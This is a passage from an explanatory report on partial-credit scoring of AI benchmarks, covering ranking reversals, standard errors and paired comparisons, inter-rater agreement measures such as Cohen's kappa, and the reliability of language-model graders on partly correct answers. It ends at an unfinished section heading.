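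They published the share of each label for 28 models, based on one answer to each question and one verdict on each answer. Fifteen of the models could read images and answered all the free-response questions. Adding half credit to five of them gives:

| Model | Fully correct | Partially correct | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.1% | 17.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 24.1% | 74.0% |
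| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.6% | 31.8% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.6% | 30.9% | 22.1% |

Half credit raises GPT-4o's score by 20 points and narrows its gap with GPT-5.2 from about 46 points to 34. It also widens GPT-4o's lead over Gemma 3 4B from about 22 points to 27, because the weakest models' answers often contain nothing correct.

Giving half credit for partially correct answers doesn't change the order of any of the 105 pairs among these 15 models. Three pairs swap order at higher weights, between 0.67 and 0.89, so lenient accuracy would give a different ranking. For example, Mistral Medium 3.1 leads GPT-4o until a partially correct answer is worth 0.88 points.

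#### Six reversals among text-only models

The other 13 models could not read images and skipped the questions that include them, so their scores are comparable only with one another. Here half credit reverses six of the 78 pairs. Five of the reversals involve the models ranked second to fifth:

| Model | Fully correct | Partially correct | Strict rank | Half credit | Half-credit rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
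| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.7% | 17.5% | 1 | 75.5% | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7% | 16.6% | 2 | 66.0% | 5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, thinking | 56.1% | 20.6% | 3 | 66.4% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9% | 25.2% | 4 | 68.5% | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 54.4% | 26.5% | 5 | 67.7% | 3 |

The sixth is between two coding models lower down, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Codestral.

Half credit changes which of the two versions of Qwen3-235B ranks higher. The thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, gave more fully correct answers, but 25.6% of its answers were incorrect, compared with 18.5% for the other version. The thinking version scores higher when a partially correct answer is worth less than a third of a point, and the other version scores higher when it is worth more, as with half credit.

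This evidence for a reversal is fragile, though. In their main evaluation, Prakash and colleagues collected three answers to each question and took a majority verdict on each answer. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B got 61.7% of the text-only free-response questions fully correct, compared with 56.2% for DeepSeek-R1. They don't report the share of partially correct answers for that evaluation, but if DeepSeek-R1's lead in partially correct answers stayed at 8.6 points, the crossing weight would rise from 0.21 to 0.64, and half credit would no longer reverse the models' order.

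### When partial credit isn't a straight line

A test with more than one level of partial correctness needs more than one weight. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, studied the marking scheme that Vietnam introduced for its school-leaving exam in 2025. One part of the exam gives candidates four statements per question and asks whether each is true or false. The official marks compare with proportional credit as follows:

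| Correct statements | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional credit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Official marks | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

They ran eight models on 632 items from past exams. Only 60 of the items require a written answer, and another 84 use the four-statement format, while the rest are ordinary multiple choice. The results therefore show how a marking scale can affect rankings, but not how well anyone can grade free-form answers. The next table gives the average mark per four-statement question:

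| Model | Proportional credit | Official marks | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.973 | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.967 | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.935 | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.926 | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.896 | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.842 | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.756 | 0.597 | 0.159 |

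Every model scores lower under the official scheme than under proportional credit, but only one pair changes order. Claude Sonnet 5 leads Qwen3.5-27B under proportional credit and trails it under the official scheme. Both leads are very small. Sonnet 5 judged about three more of the 336 statements correctly, and Qwen3.5-27B's official lead is about a quarter of a mark over all 84 questions.

The official scheme rewards a model whose errors fall on the same few questions. In the 2026 biology exam, Nguyen and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B with a fixed sequence of true and false answers that they chose without looking at the questions. Both got 11 of 16 statements right. The model got 3, 2, 3 and 3 right on the four questions, for 1.75 marks, while the fixed sequence got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right, for 2.35 marks. This is an awkward result for a scheme meant to discourage partial knowledge, although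 luck matters a lot with only four questions.

The test for a safe lead also works for scales like this one. It compares how often the two models get at least one statement correct, at least two, and so on up to four. A model that is never behind in these comparisons can't lose under any scale where an extra correct statement never lowers the mark. In the biology example, neither the model nor the fixed sequence has a safe lead, because the model got at least two statements correct more often, but the fixed sequence got four correct more often.

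#### Changing the rule after the answers are in

In *INS-ActBench*, Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) tested nine models on actuarial work, the mathematics of insurance and risk. One part has 1,149 multiple-choice questions, again not free-form, each with several right options. They first scored an answer as correct only if it included every right option and no others, then rescored the same answers with half credit for incomplete selections. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 55.5% to 69.5% and overtook GPT-5.5, which rose from 56.3% to 64.3%. Near the bottom of the ranking, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B overtook Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-14B.

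The gains imply that 28% of Gemini's answers and 16% of GPT-5.5's were partially correct. The crossing weight is therefore only about 0.07, and any partial credit above that would put Gemini first. But the models had been told that an incomplete selection would earn nothing, so they had a reason to include options they were unsure of. If they had been told they would get half credit, they might have answered differently, and the ranking could have changed again.

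### Is the reversal larger than the noise?

A different sample of questions would give slightly different shares, and two close models might swap places for that reason alone. The size of this effect depends on how much the score varies from one answer to the next. An answer scores 1 with probability f, w with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average squared score is f + w²p. Subtracting the square of the average score gives the variance per answer:

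V = f + w²p − S²

The standard error of a model's score, its typical chance variation, is √(V/n) for n independent questions. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that some published results use S(1 − S) as the variance even when answers can earn partial credit. That formula is right only if every score is 0 or 1. With partial credit, it overstates the variance by w(1 − w)p, which is p/4 at half credit. For GPT-4o's computer architecture score, with 40.2% partial answers, it would give a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 1.2.

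#### The 0.6-point gap

At half credit and without a penalty, ChatGPT Plus led Gemini Advanced by 0.6 points on 1,335 questions. The variance per answer is 0.190 for ChatGPT Plus and 0.200 for Gemini Advanced, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

√(1.19² + 1.22²) = 1.71 points

The 95% confidence interval then runs from 2.7 points in Gemini's favour to 3.9 in ChatGPT's.

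This overstates the uncertainty, because both assistants answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences. It can also be calculated from the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the models' scores:

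SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r SE_A SE_B)

Yang and colleagues don't report the correlation r. If it were 0.5, the value Miller uses as an illustration, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points and the interval would run from −1.8 to 3.0. Distinguishing a 0.6-point lead from chance would take a correlation of about 0.97, or roughly 21,000 questions at a correlation of 0.5. Gemini's 1.0-point lead on strict accuracy could also be due to chance. The data don't show that either assistant is better, with or without half credit, so they don't establish a reversal.

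The 0.1-point lead of ChatGPT Plus over Meta SG is even weaker evidence. Subtracting points for errors spreads the scores out, and the variance becomes

V = f + w²p + k²i − S²

The variance for ChatGPT Plus is 0.71 with the penalty, almost four times what it is without. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, more than 20 times the lead.

#### What pairing can detect

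A paired comparison can settle some close cases. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions and get the same label on 800 of them. The other 200 divide as follows:

| Difference at half credit | Questions |
|---|---|
| B ahead by 1 point | 10 |
| B ahead by half a point | 110 |
| A ahead by half a point | 70 |
| A ahead by 1 point | 10 |

B leads by 20 points over 1,000 questions, or 2.0 percentage points. The squared differences between the two models' scores on each question add up to 65, which gives a variance of about 0.065 and a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, so B's lead is probably real. Treating the two models' scores as independent, with a variance of 0.19 each, would give a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether B's lead is real.

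The overall shares are enough to find the crossing weight, but a reader needs the label for every question to judge whether a reversal is due to chance. With those labels, the reader can repeat the paired comparison at w = 0 and w = 0.5 and test whether the lead at each weight could be due to chance.

Half credit reverses the ranking in the actuarial results, but only one of the two leads is clear. GPT-5.5's 0.8-point lead under the original rule is well within chance variation, while Gemini's 5.2-point lead at half credit is about three standard errors, even without pairing the models' scores by question. However, this calculation treats the questions as independent, and questions about the same insurance case may not be. Miller found that allowing for related questions can more than triple a standard error, and doubling it would be enough to put Gemini's lead in doubt.

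Other sources of error can add to this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. Grading mistakes can also change which of two models ranks higher, and asking more questions doesn't necessarily remove those mistakes.

When a table compares many models, a few close pairs could also change places by luck. The 28 computer architecture models, for example, form 183 comparable pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, tests every pair and applies a correction such as Holm's, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models at once, so a test builder can check whether the models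 differ at all before looking for particular reversals.

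## How consistently do people apply the rubric?

Two people who grade the same answers with the same rubric usually agree on most labels, and several studies report agreement of about 90%. Overall agreement can be this high even when graders often disagree about which answers are partially correct, because the other answers are easier to label.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two graders label the same 100 answers without consulting each other, with these results:

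| | B: fully correct | B: partially correct | B: incorrect | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fully correct | 50 | 8 | 0 | 58 |
| A: partially correct | 6 | 12 | 3 | 21 |
| A: incorrect | 0 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Total for B | 56 | 23 | 21 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers to which both graders gave the same label, here (50 + 12 + 18)/100, or 0.80.

The graders would sometimes agree even if they weren't reading the answers. If each assigned labels at random but kept to the totals above, both would choose "fully correct" for 0.58 × 0.56, or 32.5%, of the answers. They would both choose "partially correct" for 4.8% and "incorrect" for 4.4%, so chance agreement is 41.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raw agreement, p_o, exceeds the chance agreement, p_e:

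κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.417) / (1 − 0.417) = 0.66

Kappa is negative when graders agree less often than chance predicts. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret using the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement predicted by chance. The graders disagreed on 20% of the answers, about a third of the 58.3% that chance predicts.

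Both figures are uncertain because they come from only 100 answers. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.72 to 0.88 for raw agreement and about 0.52 to 0.79 for kappa.

#### Agreement on each label

Agreement specific to one label is twice the number of answers to which both graders gave it, divided by the total number of times either grader used it:

- Fully correct: 2 × 50 / (58 + 56) = 0.88
- Partially correct: 2 × 12 / (21 + 23) = 0.55
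- Incorrect: 2 × 18 / (21 + 21) = 0.86

When one grader calls an answer partially correct, the other agrees only 55% of the time. Raw agreement is the average of this figure and the equivalent figures for the other two labels, weighted by how often the graders use each label. The partial label makes up only 22% of all labels, so it doesn't lower the average much. But it lies between the other two labels, and all 20 disagreements involve it. The graders disagreed 14 times about whether an answer was fully or partially correct, and six times about whether it was partially correct or incorrect.

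#### Weighted kappa and half credit

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. With linear weights on three labels, a disagreement of one step counts as half a disagreement, and one of two steps counts in full. The 20 one-step disagreements therefore count as 10, or 0.10 per answer, and chance predicts 0.411:

κ_w = 1 − 0.10 / 0.411 = 0.76

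Quadratic weights, the other common choice, count a one-step disagreement as only a quarter, which raises the result to 0.85.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) point out in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* that any distance between ordered categories is arbitrary, and that equal distances are only a common assumption. With three labels, linear weights make this assumption, and so does giving half credit for partially correct answers. The figure of 0.10 is the average difference between the two graders' scores for the same answer when partially correct answers get half credit.

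A test builder who gives partial answers a different weight, w, can adjust kappa to match. A disagreement between "fully correct" and "partially correct" then counts as 1 − w, and one between "partially correct" and "incorrect" counts as w. For the same 100 answers, this gives:

| Partial-credit weight (w) | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| 0 (strict) | 0.71 |
| 0.5 (half credit) | 0.76 |
| 1 (lenient) | 0.82 |

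These graders are most consistent under lenient scoring, which ignores their 14 disagreements over whether an answer was fully or partially correct. A linearly weighted kappa measures how consistent the half-credit scores are, but strict accuracy based on the same labels may be less consistent.

Many papers describe kappa in words, calling values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". On that scale, agreement in the example is substantial with linear weights and almost perfect with quadratic weights. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such labels. They recommend reporting kappa alongside the frequency of each category and a simple measure such as raw agreement.

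### Two raters with different thresholds

Eroğlu and Eroğlu (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, asked three models how to manage abnormal cervical screening results in 60 invented cases. With two prompts and three repetitions, this produced 1,080 responses. The two authors, both specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology, labelled every response independently, without seeing which model or prompt had produced it. They used three labels:

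- Exact correct: the recommendation fully matches the guidelines.
- Safe but imperfect: the response is safe but has incomplete wording, omits an acceptable alternative or gets a minor detail wrong.
- Unsafe major error: the recommendation is wrong enough to risk meaningful harm.

The middle label also covered responses that chose an option the guidelines accept but don't prefer.

The raters agreed on 960 of 1,080 responses (88.9%). Kappa was 0.770 without weights and 0.839 with linear weights. All 120 disagreements involved the middle label, "safe but imperfect", so neither rater called a response exactly correct when the other called it unsafe. The published counts imply that agreement specific to the middle label was about two-thirds, compared with more than 90% for each of the other labels.

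Of the 120 disagreements, 92 were between "exact correct" and "safe but imperfect". In 81 of those, the first rater gave the higher label. Careless mistakes would probably have split more evenly, so the second rater likely had a stricter standard for "exact correct". The share of exactly correct responses is 6.5 percentage points higher under the first rater's labels than under the second's, and a half-credit score would be 3.1 points higher. The other 28 disagreements, over whether a response was unsafe, split almost evenly, 13 to 15.

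The raters then discussed their 120 disagreements and settled on the first rater's label in 116 of them, so the final results are almost entirely one person's labels. That person may have been right each time, but nobody can check now because the raters had no written manual for settling disagreements and didn't archive the responses.

Eroğlu and Eroğlu recalculated their main measure, the share of responses without an unsafe error, from each rater's labels separately. The results differed by at most 2.8 percentage points, and the models kept the same order. This is reassuring about unsafe errors, but the measure doesn't depend on the boundary where the raters disagreed most. Both raters had also helped write the cases and the answer key, so their agreement is weak evidence of how consistently outsiders would apply the same labels.

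### Blinded reviewers and a third opinion

In Kong and colleagues' comparison of Dingent with a simpler program, two reviewers independently labelled all 330 outputs in random order, without seeing the system names or any automated labels. They used the partial label for answers that had a limited omission or were imprecise on a point that wasn't central.

The reviewers agreed on 304 of 330 outputs (92.1%), with a kappa of 0.856, and a third person decided the other 26. Kong and colleagues calculated agreement before the third person stepped in. Agreement can't be measured from the final labels, because each output has only one.

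Some of the agreement required no judgement, because 21 of the attempts had crashed or exceeded a limit and were incorrect by rule. Assuming the reviewers agreed on all 21, they agreed on 91.6% of the rest, so excluding these attempts changes the agreement rate only slightly.

More importantly, the paper's main results don't show which labels the reviewers disagreed about. Only 42 outputs were finally labelled partially correct. If all 26 disagreements involved that label, as in the cervical-screening study, agreement specific to that label was between 0.55 and 0.76. The two systems differed by only five fully correct answers, so the third person's decisions could have determined which system came first.

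### Do examiners agree with themselves?

The same grader can also score the same answer differently on another occasion. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026), three doctors used the usual scale of 0, 0.5 or 1 to score 902 answers that medical students wrote to 12 exam questions on liver and digestive disease. Each doctor scored every answer twice, at least three months apart.

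Between pairs of examiners, kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 and quadratically weighted kappa from 0.90 to 0.92. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.05 to 0.07 points on average. The examiners' agreement with their own earlier scores varied more:

| Examiner | Kappa | Quadratically weighted kappa | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.009 |
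| 3 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

By unweighted kappa, Examiner 3 agreed less with their own earlier scores than with either colleague's scores. Weighting raises Examiner 3's kappa a lot, which suggests that most of their changes were by half a point. It hardly changes Examiner 1's kappa, which suggests that many of Examiner 1's changes were between no credit and full credit. The second round of grading was needed to show that some disagreement between examiners probably came from individual inconsistency rather than different standards.

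Agreement also varied between questions. Sidali and colleagues suspect that the questions with lower agreement were imprecise or had incomplete grading guidance. This is plausible, because the teachers who wrote the questions had not supplied guidelines for all of them, but the researchers didn't test it by rewriting the guidance.

### Why kappa collapses when most answers are good

In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* (Gül, Çolak and colleagues, 2026), two gum-disease specialists scored 420 chatbot responses for accuracy on a five-point scale. They gave identical scores to 71.4% of the responses and differed by at most one point on 96.9%. Quadratically weighted kappa was only 0.184, which seems to contradict those percentages.

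This is because nearly all the scores were high, with average accuracy ranging from 4.46 to 4.88 out of 5 across the seven chatbots. Two people who give mostly fives will usually be within a point of each other even if they assign their scores at random. Random scoring would therefore produce very little disagreement, and the specialists' disagreement was 82% of that amount.

An example with two categories shows the effect more clearly. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), judging 52 fit and one unfit. The agreement expected by chance was 86%, so kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the counts so that the vets agreed on 27 fit and 26 unfit dogs, with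 the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

The low kappa still reflects real disagreement about which dogs to reject. Agreement specific to "yes" was 94%, but agreement specific to "no" was only 22%. Of the eight dogs that at least one vet rejected, both vets rejected only one. This problem is hidden in raw agreement, and a low kappa is a sign of it but doesn't show that it lies in the "no" judgments.

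Quadratically weighted kappa roughly estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain. In the gum-disease study, the low kappa put that share at about 18%, with the rest coming from the raters. Gül and colleagues reread some of the lowest-scoring responses and found that a few matched the reference answer in substance, including one about whether gum disease can get better without treatment. The two specialists could tell that the chatbots were generally accurate, but their individual scores were a poor guide to which of two good responses was better.

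Kappa can be lower even when raw agreement is higher. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts who checked a language model's annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.067 because they marked nearly everything correct.

This makes kappa hard to compare across tests. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), in which people graded models' answers to riddles, reports values from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda, leaving out two communities with too few correct answers. Each community had its own riddles and its own mix of right and wrong answers, so the Luganda graders weren't necessarily more careful. Kappa can also fall on a single test as models improve, even if the graders work as before. A test builder can partly avoid this by double-grading a sample in which all three labels are common, as long as the report doesn't present the sample's raw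 agreement as the whole test's.

### What makes graders agree more?

Raters can disagree even when they share a rubric. In Sollerman's *How Raters Differ*, six experienced teachers used the same rubrics to rate 74 students' spoken mathematics. Exact agreement was low, and some teachers were systematically stricter than others, like the second rater in the cervical-screening study.

Written examples have the most direct support as a way to make scoring more consistent. In *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds*, scores varied less between raters when they compared primary-school pupils' texts with sample texts. But those raters were judging the quality of writing, and samples may help more with that than with factual answers. Sidali and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of sample answers for a question and the examiners' agreement with the majority. However,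 twelve questions are too few to rule out a relationship, and the samples were mainly meant to guide language-model graders.

Graders often prepare by practising together on examples. The gum-disease specialists did this before they started, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the practice helped. In *Sambedömning för ökad likvärdighet?*, Thornberg and Jönsson (2015) reviewed research on teachers who assess work together because, they said, claims of improved reliability often lack scientific support.

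The case for listing key points rests more on logic than on experiments. A note that makes the Palace of Versailles required and the Hall of Mirrors optional gives two graders one less reason to disagree. The raters in Bulian and colleagues' study of answer equivalence also did better once the question itself specified what an answer must not omit or add. But studies with language models as graders, which may respond differently from people, suggest that more detail doesn't always help. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the official answer alone gave the same reliability as a full rubric, and in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), splitting the rubric into a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement.

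#### Blinding can lower agreement

Blinding graders protects against bias, but it may lower agreement. If two graders both expect a famous model to be right, they may agree more often when they can see its name. In a small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people first checked a language model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 texts and agreed with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without seeing the model's labels, their agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The lower figure is more trustworthy because the model's labels could not influence both people towards the same choice.

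Removing names may not hide which model wrote an answer. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers might have recognised a system by its style. Gül and colleagues tried to remove stylistic cues too, but editing an answer heavily enough to disguise its style risks changing what it says.

#### Dropping the middle label

Test builders can also raise agreement by giving graders fewer labels. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of systems that write long research reports, found that agreement between people and language models rose by about 20 percentage points when they graded with two labels instead of three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the test better at telling answers apart.

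The rise alone doesn't establish that. The measure was macro F1, the average of the agreement on each label. In the worked example of 100 answers, that average is 0.76. It rises to 0.86 if partially correct answers count as incorrect, and to 0.91 if they count as fully correct, even though the graders' judgments are the same. Some of the gain from dropping a label is therefore arithmetic, and without the label we no longer know which answers were incomplete.

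#### What a third grader adds

A third grader who settles disagreements can make the final labels more accurate, though the first two graders won't agree any more often. Suppose each grader is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The first two are then both right on 81% of answers, and exactly one is right on 18%. If the third grader decides those 18% with 90% accuracy, another 16.2% of answers are labeled correctly, for a total of 97.2%.

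That is the same accuracy as a majority vote of three people who all grade every answer. Sidali and colleagues set their final scores by such a vote, and gave 0.5 points to an answer that got three different scores. Kong and colleagues called in the third person only for disputes, which takes much less work.

The calculation assumes that graders make mistakes independently, which isn't true if they misread the rubric in the same way. If the first two graders both overlook a missing element and mark an answer fully correct, the answer doesn't go to the third grader. To find such cases, the third grader would also have to check a sample of the answers the first two agreed on.

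## How well do language models apply the rubric?

Language models usually recognise answers that are plainly right or plainly wrong, but they are much less reliable on answers that are partly right. Their mistakes within a single test also tend to be mostly too lenient or mostly too strict, and which of the two varies between tests.

### What goes into the prompt

An LLM grader is an ordinary language model with a grading task in its prompt. The prompt normally contains the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer, a definition of each label and sometimes a few graded examples. For the question about the Treaty of Versailles, the prompt might define a partially correct answer as one that gives only the date or only the place, give "28 June 1919" as an example, and include an instruction to reply with one label. A program then reads the label and adds it to the count.

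Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Finance Bench*, used language models to grade 330 answers to questions about companies' climate reports. The models were told to reply with only a number standing for incorrect, incomplete or correct. A person had labelled each answer on the same scale. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, matched the person's label on 50.0% of the answers without the question in the prompt and 54.2% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from 2024, matched on 68.8% with the question included.

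The choice of model made a much bigger difference than including the question, where Llama's gain was only 14 answers. Including the question should still help, because a grader who can't see it can't tell required details from background.

Other researchers have the model judge one criterion at a time. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate prompt for each of the ten criteria in a biology rubric. In each prompt, they told the model that it was an expert in biology assessment, described the criterion, and told it to ignore the rest of the answer. They then gave graded student answers as examples, half of which met the criterion. The model judged each answer three times on each criterion, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

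### Where graders go wrong

The confusion matrix for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the climate test shows which answers caused the trouble:

| Person's label | Claude: incorrect | Claude: incomplete | Claude: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 83 | 6 | 4 | 93 |
| Incomplete | 25 | 24 | 14 | 63 |
| Correct | 18 | 36 | 120 | 174 |

Claude gave the same label as the person to 89% of the incorrect answers and 69% of the correct ones, but only 38% of the incomplete ones. Agreement specific to each label was 0.76 for "incorrect", 0.77 for "correct" and 0.37 for "incomplete". Agreement between the two doctors who graded advice on cervical screening was about two-thirds on their middle label.

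Only one person labelled each answer, so this matrix can't show how much of the disagreement came from Claude's mistakes. Two people might also have disagreed about which answers were incomplete.

#### Two questions, ten criteria

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues compared language models with a human expert at grading 304 test answers from 152 high-school students. Each student explained in Hebrew why carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke makes exercise harder and, in a second answer, why anaemia does. The biology educator who had developed the rubric marked which of the ten criteria each answer met, and the researchers treated those marks as the true labels. A second expert then graded the same answers, as did three language models given ten examples per criterion. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, DictaBERT, on graded answers from 669 earlier students.

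The table gives the average number of criteria, out of ten, on which each grader differed from the first expert. Each cell shows the smoking question first and the anaemia question second.

| Criteria met | Second expert | Trained model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 1.10 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.80 / 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.08 / 0.50 | 0.23 / 0.75 | 1.32 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 5.14 |
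| 4 | 0.45 / 0.14 | 1.27 / 0.86 | 2.25 / 2.50 | 2.17 / 2.62 | 1.33 / 4.25 |
| 6 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 1.29 | 2.96 / 2.61 | 2.43 / 2.78 | 1.61 / 4.06 |
| 8 | 0.12 / 0.42 | 0.56 / 1.23 | 1.38 / 1.32 | 1.38 / 1.82 | 0.88 / 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 1.18 | 0.09 / 0 | 0.18 / 0 | 0.09 / 2.18 |

The second expert differed from the first by less than one criterion at every level. Both GPT models were almost perfect on complete answers, but they got between two and three criteria wrong on answers that met four to six. GPT-5.2 was no better than the older GPT-4o.

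One might suspect that mixed answers simply offer more ways to go wrong. Suppose a grader wrongly credits each missing criterion with probability a and wrongly rejects each met criterion with probability b, whatever the answer. For an answer that meets k criteria, the expected number of errors is

(10 − k)a + kb

This is a straight line from 10a to 10b, so it can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. For GPT-5.2 on the smoking question, the ends are 1.10 and 0.09, which predicts about 0.6 errors at k = 5, but the actual figure was 2.70. The model therefore judged individual criteria less accurately when an answer met only some of them. Perhaps students who half understand a topic also write about it vaguely, although the second expert still agreed with the first.

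Many of these errors would not change a three-way label. An answer that meets five criteria is labelled partially correct whether the grader credits it with three or seven. The study also counted differences without recording their direction, and a grader that wrongly credits one criterion and misses another would still reach the right total.

#### Training, examples and one strange result

The trained model never averaged more than about 1.5 errors at any level, which is clearly better than the GPT models on mixed answers. But it was trained on marks from the same expert whose marks were treated as correct, so it may have learned that person's habits as well as the rubric. It also needed hundreds of graded answers to each question, which a test with thousands of questions and one reference answer for each doesn't provide.

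Adding examples to the prompt is cheaper but reduced errors less. With two examples per criterion, GPT-4o averaged 1.89 errors on the smoking question and 2.01 on the anaemia question. The averages fell to 1.51 and 1.47 with six examples, and to 1.40 and 1.38 with ten.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the three language models on the smoking question, with an average of 0.91 errors, but by far the worst on the anaemia question, with 3.86. When an answer to the anaemia question met no criteria, Claude still credited it with more than five. This difference is hard to explain, because the two questions share a rubric and call for the same kind of explanation. The researchers note that the prompts were originally written for GPT-4o, but that applies to both questions. A fault in the set-up is also possible. Checking Claude on the smoking question alone would not have revealed its poor scoring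 on the anaemia question.

The drop was measured on only two questions, both about the same part of biology, so it is unclear how typical its size is. But the climate test had a result in the same direction, with a different subject, a different model and a single three-way label.

### Does the middle label add only ambiguity?

If graders are unreliable on partial answers, test builders might do better to drop the partial label, which *ResearchRubrics* says adds ambiguity. Agreement between its nine experts and each of three language models, measured by macro F1, was 0.53 to 0.57 with three labels for each rubric item and 0.72 to 0.76 with two.

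Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, found a difference in the same direction with 3,695 judgements on 12 reports:

| Grader | Two labels | Three labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 | 0.087 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 | 0.235 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 | 0.122 |

In both studies, the graders always chose from three labels. The researchers calculated the two-label figures afterwards by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The graders' verdicts stayed the same, so the gain comes entirely from merging two labels, as in the earlier example with two human graders.

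The same recount can be done on the climate data. Merging "incomplete" with "incorrect" raises exact agreement between Claude and the person from 69% to 78%, and macro F1 from 0.63 to 0.78. Cohen's kappa rises only from 0.51 to 0.57. Merging "incomplete" with "correct" instead gives 84% agreement, which Mankour and colleagues report as a "soft match".

To see what merging throws away, we can score the person's labels with half credit and average them within each of Claude's labels:

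| Claude's label | Answers | Average score from the person's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 126 | 0.24 |
| Incomplete | 66 | 0.73 |
| Correct | 138 | 0.92 |

Claude was a poor judge of which answers were incomplete. But the answers it labeled partially correct were much better than those it labeled incorrect, and the person judged more than half of them correct. Counting them as incorrect would group answers worth about 0.73 with answers worth about 0.24, so the middle label, though noisy, carries information that two labels would lose.

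*ResearchRubrics* also argues that partial credit doesn't help to tell systems apart. Its three systems rank in the same order with or without partial credit, and the gap between first and last is slightly wider without it (12.8 points against 11.1). This gives the claim some support, but three systems are too few to test it properly, particularly when one trails the other two by about ten points.

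The ambiguity also varies between tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which graded for both, had higher agreement with people using three labels in *DRBench Pro* (0.81) than using two in *ResearchRubrics* (0.76). Each item in *DRBench Pro* tests whether a report covers one specific relationship between two things, such as a person and a company. *ResearchRubrics* also has items on clarity, synthesis and requirements that the user never stated. "Partially" probably has a clearer meaning for a fact than for a quality of writing such as clarity.

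The choice of labels can change how graders rank. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked second of the three graders when there were two labels and last when there were three, so it could tell satisfied items from the rest but was bad at separating partially satisfied items from failed ones.

Neither study shows how a grader behaves when it has only two labels. It might choose "satisfied" in many cases it would otherwise have labelled "partial". Collecting three labels and merging them later, as Huang and colleagues do for their published scores, avoids that uncertainty and lets readers undo the merger.

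### Too strict or too lenient?

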